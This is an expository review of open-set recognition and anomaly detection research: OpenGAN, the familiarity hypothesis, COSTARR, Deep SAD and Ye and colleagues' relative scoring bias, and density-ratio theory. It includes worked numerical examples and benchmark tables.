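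Kong and Ramanan also tested a detector built from a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, in which a generator learns to produce fake examples while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. A discriminator trained on normal data might therefore recognize anomalies, but earlier attempts to use one had worked badly. If the generator gets too good, its fakes look normal and the discriminator is no longer useful for detecting anomalies. Choosing the final version of the discriminator, or the one with the lowest training error, did not work. Kong and Ramanan got good results by saving many versions and keeping the one that best separated normal data from a set of real outliers. Their OpenGAN-0 uses real outliers only for this choice, while the full OpenGAN also trains on them.

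Averaging their AUROCs separately for familiar and unfamiliar sources gives:

| Detector | Same source as the training or selection outliers | The other three sources |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier on pixels | 0.999 | 0.512 |
| Plain classifier on features | 0.991 | 0.893 |
| OpenGAN-0 on features | 0.997 | 0.980 |
| OpenGAN on features | 0.999 | 0.980 |

The pixel classifier was almost perfect on the outlier source it had trained on but, on average, no better than chance on the others. After training with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, its AUROC on handwritten digits was 0.101, so it nearly always ranked digits as more normal than the normal data. Using features instead of pixels helped a great deal, probably because features discard many superficial differences between datasets. OpenMax did poorly in this comparison, averaging an AUROC of 0.686, against 0.754 for the network's maximum probability.

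OpenGAN-0's success shows that a few real outliers can help choose a model even if the detector never trains on them. However, most of these test images plainly differed from the normal data. Kong and Ramanan also tested a harder task, finding unfamiliar objects such as strollers within street scenes. OpenGAN-0 scored only 0.709, slightly below the 0.721 achieved by using the maximum probability. A plain classifier on features scored 0.861 after training on other unlabelled objects from the same kind of scene, and the full OpenGAN scored 0.885. For these subtler anomalies, training on relevant outliers helped much more than using them to choose a model.

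### Better classifiers reject better

Training a better classifier may be a simpler way to improve rejection. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, compared methods that use no outliers for training or for choosing a model. Across the standard benchmarks, accuracy on known classes correlated at 0.95 with AUROC on unknown ones. They then trained an ordinary classifier for longer, with more varied distortions of its training images and other standard improvements, and used its largest logit as the score. This classifier beat the best earlier results on four of six benchmarks.

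One proposed explanation is based on *calibration*, the match between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. More accurate classifiers should be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a more reliable sign of error. But calibration concerns only images from the known classes, so it doesn't guarantee low confidence on anything else.

The correlation was weaker on ImageNet, where Vaze and colleagues compared many network designs. It was 0.63 for unknown classes that differed clearly from the known ones and 0.88 for similar classes, but at least 0.99 within a single family of networks. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) point out in *COSTARR*, citing Bitterwolf and colleagues, that over 40% of the supposedly unknown data in these ImageNet tests overlaps with the known classes.

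Recent results in other fields fit the pattern. *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026) reports over 99.5% accuracy at recognizing known cows by their muzzles, and AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.996 for detecting unknown ones. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), accuracy on known types of epileptic seizure was only 55% to 74%, and two scores for detecting unknown types had average AUROCs of 0.551 and 0.642. The comparison can't show that accuracy caused the difference in detection, because the tasks are very different and some tasks may be harder in both respects.

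Even an accurate classifier has to trade errors on unknown classes against errors on known ones. *CAPTA* (2026) describes a system that identifies which language model is running an AI agent, and tests it on 20 known models and five unknown ones. A stricter threshold raised detection of the unknown models from 79.7% to 94.5%, but reduced correct identification of the known models from 98.6% to 89.8%.

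Averages can also hide which unknown classes a classifier mistakes for known ones. Scheirer and colleagues proposed measuring difficulty by *openness*, 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes)). With six known classes and four unknown ones, openness is 1 − √(12/16), or 13%, whatever the four classes are. Vaze and colleagues found that the choice of unknown classes affected performance much more than openness did. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to accept, with high confidence, new classes that closely resemble known ones. *GHOST* shows that performance can also vary greatly from one known class to another.

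### Do detectors notice novelty, or only missing familiarity?

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that the largest logit works as a score mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

A logit is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the "dog" logit gives a weight of 3 to fur, 3 to ears, 2 to a snout and 0 to everything else. A photograph of a dog that activates all three features at strength 1 gets a logit of 8. An unknown animal with fur but no recognizable ears or snout gets 3, which is low enough to be flagged as unknown. A dog standing beside an unfamiliar machine still gets 8, because the machine's features have a weight of 0.

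To test the hypothesis, Dietterich and Guyer first counted active features in a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Images from known classes strongly activated about ten features on average, and images from the other four classes about six. They then trained a second network on eight kinds of object and blurred the objects in photographs to find which features responded to them. In the photograph with the highest novelty score, the logit was 7.5 below the average for known images. Features that normally support the class accounted for 6.2 of this drop because they were less active than usual. Another 1.1 came from features that count against the class and normally show little activity when the object is visible. Across all 857 photographs of new kinds of object, the reduced activity of supporting features explained virtually all of the variation in the novelty score.

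They also tested three predictions:

- **Hidden objects should cause false alarms.** Blurring the known objects reduced AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540, since a blurred familiar object also lacks familiar features.
- **Extra classes should help.** Adding 80 labelled classes to the training of a network with ten known classes raised AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886. The extra classes gave the network more specific features, although new kinds of object still activated fewer of them than known kinds did.
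- **The largest logit should beat distance in feature space.** On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.883, against 0.597 for Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class mean, allowing for how much they normally vary.

The third result doesn't hold everywhere. In one test on remote-sensing images, *RSAJEV* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.994 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.963 for the classifier's confidence. The evidence on feature strength is also mixed. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that an earlier method, PostMax, relies on unknown images having longer feature vectors than known ones, whereas Dhamija and colleagues observed the opposite. Rabinowitz and colleagues find no consistent pattern. The blurring experiment is better evidence for the hypothesis because it links the score to particular features.

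If the hypothesis is right, the detector should miss an anomaly that has all the familiar features, however strange it is in other ways. Dietterich and Guyer give the example of a photograph with a familiar object next to a new one. The familiar object produces a high logit, so the new one goes undetected. They suggest finding the objects first and scoring each separately. This would help with such photographs, but not with a single object that looks familiar and has something wrong with it, such as forged evidence.

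Rabinowitz and colleagues reply that networks often do respond to unfamiliar content, but the last layer discards the response. For each class, that layer gives small weights to the many features that are useful only for recognizing other classes, so an unexpected feature may be strongly active and still barely change the winning logit. Their method, COSTARR, compares an image's features, both before and after the class weights are applied, with the averages for its predicted class. It then multiplies the similarity by the scaled logit. For one ImageNet class, the average logits were 8.96 for known images and 8.14 for the unknown images most easily mistaken for it, which makes the two groups hard to separate by logit. The average COSTARR scores were further apart, at 0.647 and 0.369.

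COSTARR also did better overall. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested it on NINCO, a collection of unknown classes that Bitterwolf and colleagues had checked for contamination, and plotted correct identification of known images against acceptance of unknown ones. With a recent network, Hiera-H, the area under the curve was 0.812 for COSTARR, 0.784 for PostMax and 0.706 for the largest logit. But it isn't clear that the discarded features were responsible. Without the scaled logit, the similarity score reached 0.807 using only the weighted features and 0.809 using either the unweighted ones alone or both together. The difference was much larger with an older network, ResNet-50, where weighted features scored 0.365 and unweighted ones 0.681. The unknown test images also came from other classes, so they don't show whether COSTARR would detect something new added to an otherwise familiar object.

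COSTARR can use only features that the network already computes. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors relying on familiar features will consistently miss anomalies whose novelty the network's features don't capture. Dietterich and Guyer compare this limit to a 1970 experiment in which kittens raised among only vertical or only horizontal lines became almost blind to lines in the other direction. A kitten raised with vertical lines would chase an upright rod but ignore it when the experimenter turned it on its side.

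## What does training on labelled anomalies do to the types left out?

Labelled anomalies can give a detector features it would otherwise lack. If a bank trains its detector on a thousand fraudulent payments it has caught, the detector will probably get better at catching similar fraud. The effect on other kinds of fraud is harder to predict, because training changes how the detector scores every payment. A detector trained with labelled anomalies does much worse on some types left out of training than one trained on normal data alone.

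### Adding anomalies to a one-class method

Deep SVDD is a one-class method that trains a network φ on normal data alone. Apart from a standard penalty on large weights, it minimises the average squared distance between the network's outputs and a fixed centre c:

(1/n) · Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖².

The network first learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs, and c is its average output on the training data at that point. After training, an example's anomaly score is the distance between its output and c. To bring normal examples together, the network has to rely on features they share, so an anomaly without those features should land farther from c. However, the loss doesn't guarantee this, because it is computed without any anomalies.

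Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, extended the method to use labels. Their version, Deep SAD, keeps the squared distance for normal examples and adds a penalty for each labelled anomaly x̃:

η / ‖φ(x̃) − c‖².

The weight η sets how much the labelled examples count, and Ruff and colleagues found that 1 worked well. The penalty for a labelled anomaly is the inverse of its squared distance from the centre. It is 4 at distance 0.5 but only 0.11 at distance 3, so training pushes anomalies outwards. Ruff and colleagues also tried subtracting the squared distance, but moving an anomaly further out can reduce that loss without limit, and training diverged. The inverse can't fall below zero. It also doesn't require anomalies to resemble one another, since they can move away from the centre in any direction.

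Liznerski and colleagues' comparison uses a one-class version of outlier exposure, with l(z) = exp(−‖z‖²), that is a later modification of Deep SAD. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) named it the *hypersphere classifier* in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*. Its loss for an anomaly, −log(1 − exp(−‖z‖²)), falls faster with distance than Deep SAD's, from 1.51 at distance 0.5 to about 0.0001 at distance 3. They got the best results by replacing ‖z‖² with √(‖z‖² + 1) − 1, which gives less weight to extreme distances and raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.945 to 0.961.

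### Where a flat boundary leads

A plain classifier has no centre, and its flat boundary can place regions on the normal side even when they contain no training data. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell healthy patients from patients with high blood pressure, which will classify a patient with dangerously low blood pressure as normal.

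Suppose that blood pressure readings average 120 in healthy patients and 160 in patients with high blood pressure, the known anomaly, and that both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A reading of 120 is then about 3,000 times as probable among healthy patients as among those with high blood pressure. A reading of 70 is very rare in both groups, but it is about 1.4 trillion times as probable among healthy patients. A classifier that learned this ratio would score 70 as far more normal than 120.

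Lau and colleagues found a similar failure in records of network traffic. They trained detectors on normal traffic and one kind of attack, then tested them on others. On new attacks that flood a server with requests, the plain classifier had an AUPR of 0.345, below the 0.431 that random scoring would give, while Deep SAD, a one-class method, had 0.899. But Deep SAD made poor use of the labels it had. On the attack type used in training, its AUPR was only 0.058, compared with 0.609 for the plain classifier. It also performed poorly on two of the other datasets, one of thyroid patients and one of harmful text, so a compact normal region does not guarantee good detection.

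### Testing each type separately

Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SAD on handwritten digits, clothing images and CIFAR-10. In each experiment, one class was normal and the labelled anomalies came from one of the other nine. The test anomalies came from all nine, so eight types were new. On average over all 90 pairings of a normal class with a training anomaly, labelled anomalies improved Deep SAD, and it performed better on the new types than a plain classifier when labels were scarce. They concluded that developers should always use labelled examples when available.

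An average over 90 pairings can rise even if detection of many individual types gets worse. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, therefore looked at each type separately. They fixed the false alarm rate at 5% and measured *recall*, the share of anomalies that a detector catches. This is 1 minus the miss rate at 5% false alarms. Their *relative scoring bias* compares two detectors with scores s and s′:

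ξ(s, s′) = recall of s′ − recall of s.

If s comes from training on normal data alone and s′ from training that also includes labelled anomalies, the value is positive when the labels helped and negative when they did harm. It can differ between anomaly types.

The study compared six models. Deep SVDD was the baseline for Deep SAD and the hypersphere classifier. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input and flags whatever it reconstructs badly, was the baseline for two models that added labelled anomalies to it. The data were pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), satellite images of soil, and recordings of radio signals on a mobile phone network.

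The radio recordings contained normal use and four types of attack, two on a narrow band of frequencies and two on a wide band. Ye and colleagues trained on 20,000 normal recordings and 2,000 of one attack type. These are the recalls for Deep SVDD, and for Deep SAD after training on two different attacks:

| Attack type | Normal data only | Plus narrowband attack A | Plus unblocked wideband attack |
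|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowband A | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Narrowband B | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Wideband, signal blocked | 0.99 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Wideband, signal unblocked | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Training Deep SAD on narrowband attack A raised its recall from almost zero to 0.99 on that attack and 0.93 on its close relative. It also ruined the model's detection of wideband attacks, which it had caught almost perfectly without labels. The other three models trained on narrowband attack A also lost much of their recall on wideband attacks. Deep SAD's average recall over the four types still rose from 0.51 to 0.70, so a developer who looked only at the average would have called this an improvement.

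In the clothing experiments, tops were the normal data:

| Type | Tops only | Plus shirts | Plus sneakers | Plus equal numbers of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Pullover | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Coat | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| Dress | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Bag | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Trousers | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Boot | 0.92 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
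| Sandal | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Sneaker | 0.55 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When shirts were the labelled anomalies, recall fell on five of the eight held-out types. The average over those eight types still rose slightly, from 0.38 to 0.40, because of large gains on pullovers and coats. Adding sneakers to the shirts restored detection of boots and greatly improved detection of sandals. But detection of trousers, which are not very similar to either shirts or sneakers, got worse in all three mixtures Ye and colleagues tried.

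The similarity ranking uses the distance between images, which is only a rough guide. Bags and dresses are equally far from shirts by this measure, but training on shirts lowered recall on bags and raised it on dresses.

### How the same training can help and harm

If anomaly scores follow a bell curve, relative scoring bias has a simple formula. Let the scores of normal data have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and let those of one anomaly type have mean μₐ and standard deviation σₐ. For a false alarm rate of 1 − q, define

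A = (σ₀ · Φ⁻¹(q) + μ₀ − μₐ) / σₐ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below t. The detector misses a share Φ(A) of the anomalies. Writing A′ for the same quantity after the new training, Ye and colleagues' formula is

ξ = Φ(A) − Φ(A′).

Suppose that normal scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 both before and after training, and that each anomaly type also has a standard deviation of 1. With false alarms fixed at 5%, the threshold is 1.645. A known type and an unseen type both start with a mean score of 2, and training moves them in opposite directions:

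| Type | Mean score before | After | Recall before | After | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 2 | 4 | 64% | 99% | +0.35 |
| Unseen | 2 | 1 | 64% | 26% | −0.38 |

In a test with equal numbers of both types, overall recall would fall only from 64% to 63% after training, even though the detector now misses nearly three quarters of the unseen type.

An unseen type can also become harder to detect even if its scores don't change. If training increased the standard deviation of the normal scores from 1 to 1.5, the threshold would have to rise to 2.47 to keep false alarms at 5%. Recall on an unseen type whose mean score stayed at 2 would then fall from 64% to 32%.

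### Why anomalies close to normal did more harm

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the large losses came when the labelled anomalies looked much like normal data, as shirts do like tops and the narrowband attacks do like ordinary radio use. The researchers suggest that such anomalies force larger changes in the scores, which affect other types unevenly.

Deep SAD's loss could explain this. The gradient of an anomaly's penalty with respect to its distance d from the centre has size 2/d³, which is 16 at d = 0.5 but only 0.07 at d = 3. A sneaker that already lies far from the tops therefore has little influence on training, while a shirt close to the centre has a lot. The network can't move the shirt away without affecting the tops, which share most of its features, so it has to start relying on whatever separates shirts from tops. Boots had been far from the centre only because of the features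 the network used before, and nothing in the loss keeps them there. This account fits the results, but Ye and colleagues didn't trace which features changed.

The amount of harm also depended on the model. Training on shirts reduced Deep SAD's recall on boots from 0.92 to 0.29, but an autoencoder's recall fell only from 0.98 to 0.90 with the same labels. On trousers, however, the autoencoder's recall fell from 0.59 to 0.07.

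The evidence that dissimilar anomalies are safe to train on is weaker than it looks, because recall on most of the types left out was already too low to fall much. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a detector that flagged inputs at random would have a recall of 0.05. When Ye and colleagues trained on a wideband attack, recall on the narrowband attacks stayed low, but it had started at only 0.03 and 0.02. With sneakers as the labelled anomalies, recall on most of the dissimilar clothing also started low. Trousers were the main exception. Deep SAD still detected them about as well as before, but the hypersphere classifier's recall fell from 0.32 to 0.11.

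The satellite images are a better test because several types started with moderate or high recall. The normal data were images of very damp grey soil. Training on red soil, which is unlike the normal data, improved Deep SAD's detection of all four held-out types. Training on damp grey soil, which is similar to the normal data, raised recall on ordinary grey soil from 0.45 to 0.92 but lowered it on soil with plant stubble from 0.40 to 0.19.

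### A few random photographs

By contrast, experiments by Liznerski and colleagues suggest that training on outliers can improve detection of types left out of training. They treated each of 30 ImageNet classes in turn as normal and the other 29 as test anomalies. The training outliers were random photographs from ImageNet classes outside those 30, so every test type was held out. The best earlier method, which used no outliers, had an average AUROC of 0.916. The plain classifier beat that with only about 256 random outliers and reached 0.977 with the full collection. The hypersphere classifier reached 0.973 and Deep SAD 0.967.

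Even training on outliers from a single class worked fairly well. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained only to tell cars from beavers was competitive at detecting things other than cars, although the test contained no beavers. This suggests that labelled anomalies can teach a detector about types other than their own.

With a single outlier image for each class, Liznerski and colleagues' hypersphere classifier reached an average AUROC of 0.793 over ten ImageNet classes, about what it achieved with 32 random images. But they found each image by searching for the highest AUROC on the test anomalies, which nobody could do for unforeseen ones. The result shows how much a detector can learn from one image, but a developer who picks an image without the test anomalies should not expect the same AUROC.

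They also searched for the worst image. With it, the plain classifier's average AUROC on the same classes was 0.263, so it usually ranked anomalies as more normal than normal data. The worst images often had colours similar to those of the normal ones. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that anomalies close to normal data can do harm. Lee and colleagues found near outliers helpful, but theirs surrounded the normal data, whereas a single near outlier can fix the boundary on only one side.

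Random photographs also helped much less on other kinds of data:

- **Subtle defects.** On the photographs of manufactured parts, the hypersphere classifier had an AUROC of about 0.70 and the plain classifier 0.66, while a specialised method reached about 0.99. Adding more random photographs made little difference.
- **Textures.** With one texture as the normal data and 46 others as anomalies, the plain classifier's AUROC was 0.733. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, reached 0.902 without training on any of the textures or outliers, so better features helped more than random photographs did.
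- **Small, simple images.** On handwritten digits and clothing, outliers added little to what Deep SVDD achieved without them. The hypersphere classifier did well with very few, but the plain classifier needed many.

### Why photographs teach so much

Ruff and colleagues proposed in 2021 that photographs make unusually informative outliers because they contain features at many scales, from fine textures to whole shapes, so a single photograph can differ from the normal data in several useful ways. To test this, they blurred 64 outlier images to remove fine detail. Even slight blurring made detection on ImageNet much worse.

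Another possible explanation is that the network learned to tell sharp images from blurred ones, because they blurred only the outliers, and then classified the test anomalies as normal because they were sharp. Sharpness would be an easy cue, like the capital letters in Hendrycks and colleagues' text experiments. Liznerski and colleagues later removed fine detail from all of the images, including the normal data and the test anomalies. The hypersphere classifier's AUROC with the best single outlier fell only from 0.793 to 0.772. That experiment used carefully chosen outliers instead of random ones, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that fine detail may be less important than the blurring test implied.

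### A classifier that learned "blue"

Coloured digits make it easier to see what a detector has learned. In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) copied handwritten digits in seven colours. Their normal data were all red digits, plus the digit 1 in any colour, so a yellow 8 was an anomaly, but a red 8 and a yellow 1 were normal.

A plain classifier trained with letters in all seven colours as auxiliary outliers had an AUROC of 0.98, even though the test contained no letters. Another classifier, trained with real examples of the anomalies it was meant to catch, but only blue ones, did worse, with an AUROC of 0.75.

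The figure of 0.75 may overstate the classifier's performance on colours other than blue. The anomalies came in six colours. If the test included equal numbers of each and the classifier ranked the blue ones perfectly, its average AUROC on the other five would be 0.70.

To find out what each classifier had learned, they trained a generator to change an anomaly as little as possible until the classifier classified it as normal. For the classifier trained on letters, the generator usually made the digit red or turned it into a one, which are the two correct ways to make it normal. For the classifier trained on blue anomalies, this roughly worked on a blue zero, but the results for a cyan five and a yellow eight didn't look like normal digits. This classifier had apparently learned to associate anomalies with blue. Blue ones were normal, so it couldn't have relied on colour alone, but it could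 have separated its training data by treating every blue digit except a one as an anomaly. Under that rule, a yellow eight would count as normal.

### What reconciles the results

Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. Liznerski and colleagues averaged AUROC over 29 held-out types, so losses on a few types would barely show. Ye and colleagues reported each type's recall at a fixed false alarm rate and compared it with that of a detector trained without labels. Detection of a type can also get worse only if the original detector could already detect it to some degree. Deep SVDD had an average AUROC of only 0.611 on the ImageNet test, so its performance had much less room to fall there than on the wideband attacks, which it caught 99% of the time.

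The training outliers also differed in how many ways they departed from normal data. Random photographs vary in colour, shape, texture and background, and so do photographs of beavers. A network that separates them from cars will probably use several features, many of which will also separate cars from ships or dogs. The blue digits all had one property the network could use as a shortcut. Using more examples doesn't solve this. Ye and colleagues trained on 2,000 recordings of a single radio attack, far more than the 256 photographs that were enough on ImageNet.

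A held-out type therefore benefits if it differs from normal data in some of the same features as the training anomalies, as narrowband attack B, pullovers and most of the ImageNet classes did. A type that differs in other ways doesn't benefit, and it can become harder to detect if training weakens the features that had made it stand out. This can happen with one-class methods too. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, detection got much worse with both Deep SAD and the hypersphere classifier.

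Developers can look for such losses by leaving each known type out of training in turn and comparing the resulting detector with one trained only on normal data. Ye and colleagues proved a bound on how many test examples are enough to estimate relative scoring bias to a given accuracy. Under that bound, halving the error takes about four times as many examples, and reaching the same error when anomalies make up 1% of the examples instead of 10% takes about a hundred times as many. The proof assumes that the anomalies in the sample are representative of those in the data the detector will be used on, which nobody can check for unforeseen anomalies.

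## What does a detector learn from known outliers, in theory?

Small datasets and imperfect networks could explain some of the harm to detecting anomaly types left out of training. A theoretical analysis can exclude both causes by working out what the best possible detector would compute with unlimited data. Bitterwolf and colleagues did this for several methods that train on outliers and found that all of them rely on the *density ratio*, which is how probable an input is under the normal data divided by how probable it is under the training outliers. The distribution of unforeseen anomalies doesn't appear in this ratio.

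### The density ratio

Write p(x|i) for the density of normal data at an input x, and p(x|o) for the density of the training outliers there. A share p(i) of the training cases is normal, and the remaining share, p(o), consists of outliers. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a training case with input x is normal is

p(i|x) = p(x|i)p(i) / [p(x|i)p(i) + p(x|o)p(o)].

A plain classifier outputs an estimate q of this probability, and its average loss at x is

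−p(i|x) · log q − (1 − p(i|x)) · log(1 − q).

This is lowest at q = p(i|x), so the best classifier outputs exactly that probability. Dividing the top and bottom of Bayes' formula by p(x|o)p(i) shows how it ranks inputs:

p(i|x) = r / (r + λ),

where r = p(x|i)/p(x|o) is the density ratio and λ = p(o)/p(i) is the number of outliers per normal example. The result rises with r whatever λ is. Adding more outliers of the same kind therefore changes the probabilities but not the order of the inputs. AUROC depends only on the order, and so do error rates at a fixed detection or false alarm rate.

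Suppose an unforeseen anomaly appears at an input where the normal data has a density of 0.001 and the training outliers have a density of 0.00001. With equal numbers of both in training, the best classifier gives the input a probability of 0.001/(0.001 + 0.00001), or 99%, of being normal, because it is rare among normal data but a hundred times rarer among the outliers. If the new type of anomaly has a density of 0.1 there and is as common as normal cases, the true probability that the input is normal is only 1%. The classifier can't account for this because its loss never involved the new type. Very low blood pressure looked healthy in Lau and colleagues' example for the same reason.

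The ratio is 0/0 at an input that neither source ever produces, so the theory doesn't determine the output there. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest choosing outliers that cover every possible input. A finite sample of images will still leave enormous gaps, where a network's output depends on its design and training.

### Density models as classifiers of noise

A perfect density model ranks inputs exactly as the best classifier of normal data against uniform noise would, even though it trains on normal data alone. If the training outliers are uniform noise, with pixel values between 0 and 1, then p(x|o) = 1 everywhere, and the density ratio is just p(x|i). A network can tell photographs from noise without learning much about what the photographs show. Bitterwolf and colleagues think the equivalence helps explain why density models do badly on images.

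Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, give an example in which even a perfect density model fails. Normal data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The anomalies have the same mean but a much smaller standard deviation, so they cluster where normal data are densest. If their standard deviation is 0.1, treating low density as the sign of an anomaly gives an AUROC of 0.06, while using the ratio of anomaly density to normal density gives 0.94.

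Zhang and Wischik think that something similar happened when density models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher probability to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) instead attributes such failures to errors in the models' density estimates. Both problems could occur together, and better estimates would fix only the second.

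A better density model can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues consider normal data with mean 0 and anomalies with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct density gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly places the mean of the normal data far below zero gives 0.92, because it scores larger numbers as more anomalous, which happens to be the right order for these anomalies.

Density also depends on how someone records the data. If squares are equally likely to have sides of any length between 0 and 1, all sizes have the same density in a file that lists sides, but small squares have a higher density than large ones in a file that lists areas. A density model would therefore rank the same squares differently. The density ratio doesn't change, because switching from sides to areas multiplies both densities by the same factor.

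Some proofs that a detector is optimal define optimality in terms of density. In *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, Morteza and Li (2021) define the ideal detector as one that flags every input whose density under the normal data is below a threshold. They assume that each normal class follows a bell curve with the same spread, and derive a score called GEM that matches this ideal. Scoring inputs by their largest class probability doesn't match it. With two classes centred on −2 and 2, an input at 6 has a largest class probability of almost 1, while an input at 0 has 0.5, even though the density at 0 is about 800 times higher.

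GEM is optimal in Morteza and Li's analysis and the energy score is not, but the energy score detected outliers better on CIFAR-10. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the energy score accepted 33.0% of outliers and GEM accepted 37.2%.

### Three scores

If the normal data have k labelled classes, a detector can also use p(y|x,i), the probability of class y on the assumption that x is normal. Bitterwolf and colleagues derive three scores, all of them higher for inputs that seem more normal:

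- **s1 = p(i|x).** A network with a background class gives this score as 1 minus the probability of that class.
- **s2 = p(i|x) · max p(y|x,i).** The same network gives this as the largest probability among the normal classes.
- **s3 = p(i|x) · [max p(y|x,i) − 1/k] + 1/k.** This is the largest class probability after outlier exposure.

The formula for s3 follows from the loss that Hendrycks and colleagues used. At an input x that could be normal or an outlier, the average loss is

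−Σ [p(i|x) · p(y|x,i) + (1 − p(i|x))/k] · log q_y,

where the sum runs over the classes and q_y is the classifier's probability for class y. The loss is lowest when each q_y equals the expression in square brackets, and the largest of these is s3. The weight on the outlier loss plays the role of λ, the number of outliers per normal example.

These are the scores for four invented inputs when there are ten classes. The top two rows continue the example of the unforeseen anomaly:

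| Input | Top class probability if normal | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen anomaly, clear class | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Unforeseen anomaly, unclear class | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Possible outlier, clear class | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Obvious outlier, clear class | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

A detector trained on uninformative outliers can still catch an unforeseen anomaly if the classifier is unsure of its class. That uncertainty lowers the anomaly's score from 0.98 to 0.50, which may be low enough to raise an alarm. If the classifier is 99% sure of a class, the score stays at 0.98 and the anomaly will probably go undetected. A normal image that could show either of two classes also scores 0.50, so catching an anomaly with that score may mean flagging the normal image too.

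The third row shows a drawback of s3. An input that is 50% likely to be an outlier scores 0.55, while an input that is 99% likely to be normal but hard to classify scores 0.50. Under s2, the two scores are nearly equal.

Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a case in which s3 fails completely. A classifier has to sort photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country, with poker chips as outliers. One side of the coin is the same for every country, so the best classifier gives each of k countries a probability of 1/k for that side. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give the same answer for a poker chip. s3 is therefore 1/k for both objects, even though they are easy to tell apart. The other scores can separate them, because p(i|x) is near 1 for the coin and near 0 for the chip.

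If the anomalies come from the same source as the training outliers, s1 gives the best possible ranking, and adding class probabilities can only make it worse. When the sources differ greatly, combining p(i|x) with the class probabilities can help, as it did when Bitterwolf and colleagues used only house numbers as training outliers. They recommend s2 when nobody knows which case applies, although the three scores performed similarly in most of their tests. They also show that energy-based training, which pushes one summary of a network's logits down for normal data and up for outliers, produces the same ranking as s1.

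### No test is best against every anomaly

The *Neyman–Pearson lemma* shows that, among all tests with the same false alarm rate, the one based on the density ratio misses the fewest anomalies, provided that the ratio uses the density of the anomalies the detector will meet. Zhang and Wischik therefore defend the ratio as principled and describe auxiliary outliers as a proxy for that unknown density, but the lemma's guarantee then covers only anomalies distributed like the proxy.

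A simple case shows how much this matters. Normal data again have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each test below flags 5% of them. The table gives the share of anomalies that each test catches:

| Test | Mean 2, standard deviation 1 | Mean −2, standard deviation 1 | Mean 0, standard deviation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag values above 1.645 | 64% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Flag values below −1.645 | 0.01% | 64% | 0% |
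| Flag values more than 1.96 from 0 | 52% | 52% | 0% |
| Flag values within 0.063 of 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 47% |

A classifier trained on anomalies around 2 would learn the test in the top row and miss nearly everything around −2. If trained on equal numbers of both, it would learn the test in the third row, which covers both sides but catches only 52% of each type instead of 64%. That test also misses every anomaly in the narrow cluster around 0. More varied training outliers widen coverage but lower the detection rate for types already covered, and they don't help with a type that differs from normal data in another way.

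Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without assumptions about which outliers are relevant. For example, if the "anomalies" have exactly the same distribution as the half of the normal data that a detector ranks as most normal, its AUROC on them is 0.25, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Few people would call such cases anomalies, since each is identical to a possible normal case, so a natural next assumption is that anomalies and normal data never overlap.

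### When normal data are enough

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies detectors that train only on normal data. It defines detection as *learnable* for a set of possible situations, each pairing normal data with anomalies, if a single algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error in each one as its training set grows.

If the collection includes every possible situation, detection isn't learnable. Suppose normal values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and anomalies from 0.5 to 1.5. A detector should flag everything between 0.5 and 1 if anomalies are more common than normal cases, and nothing in that range if they are rarer. It can't learn which is true from normal training data, however many examples there are.

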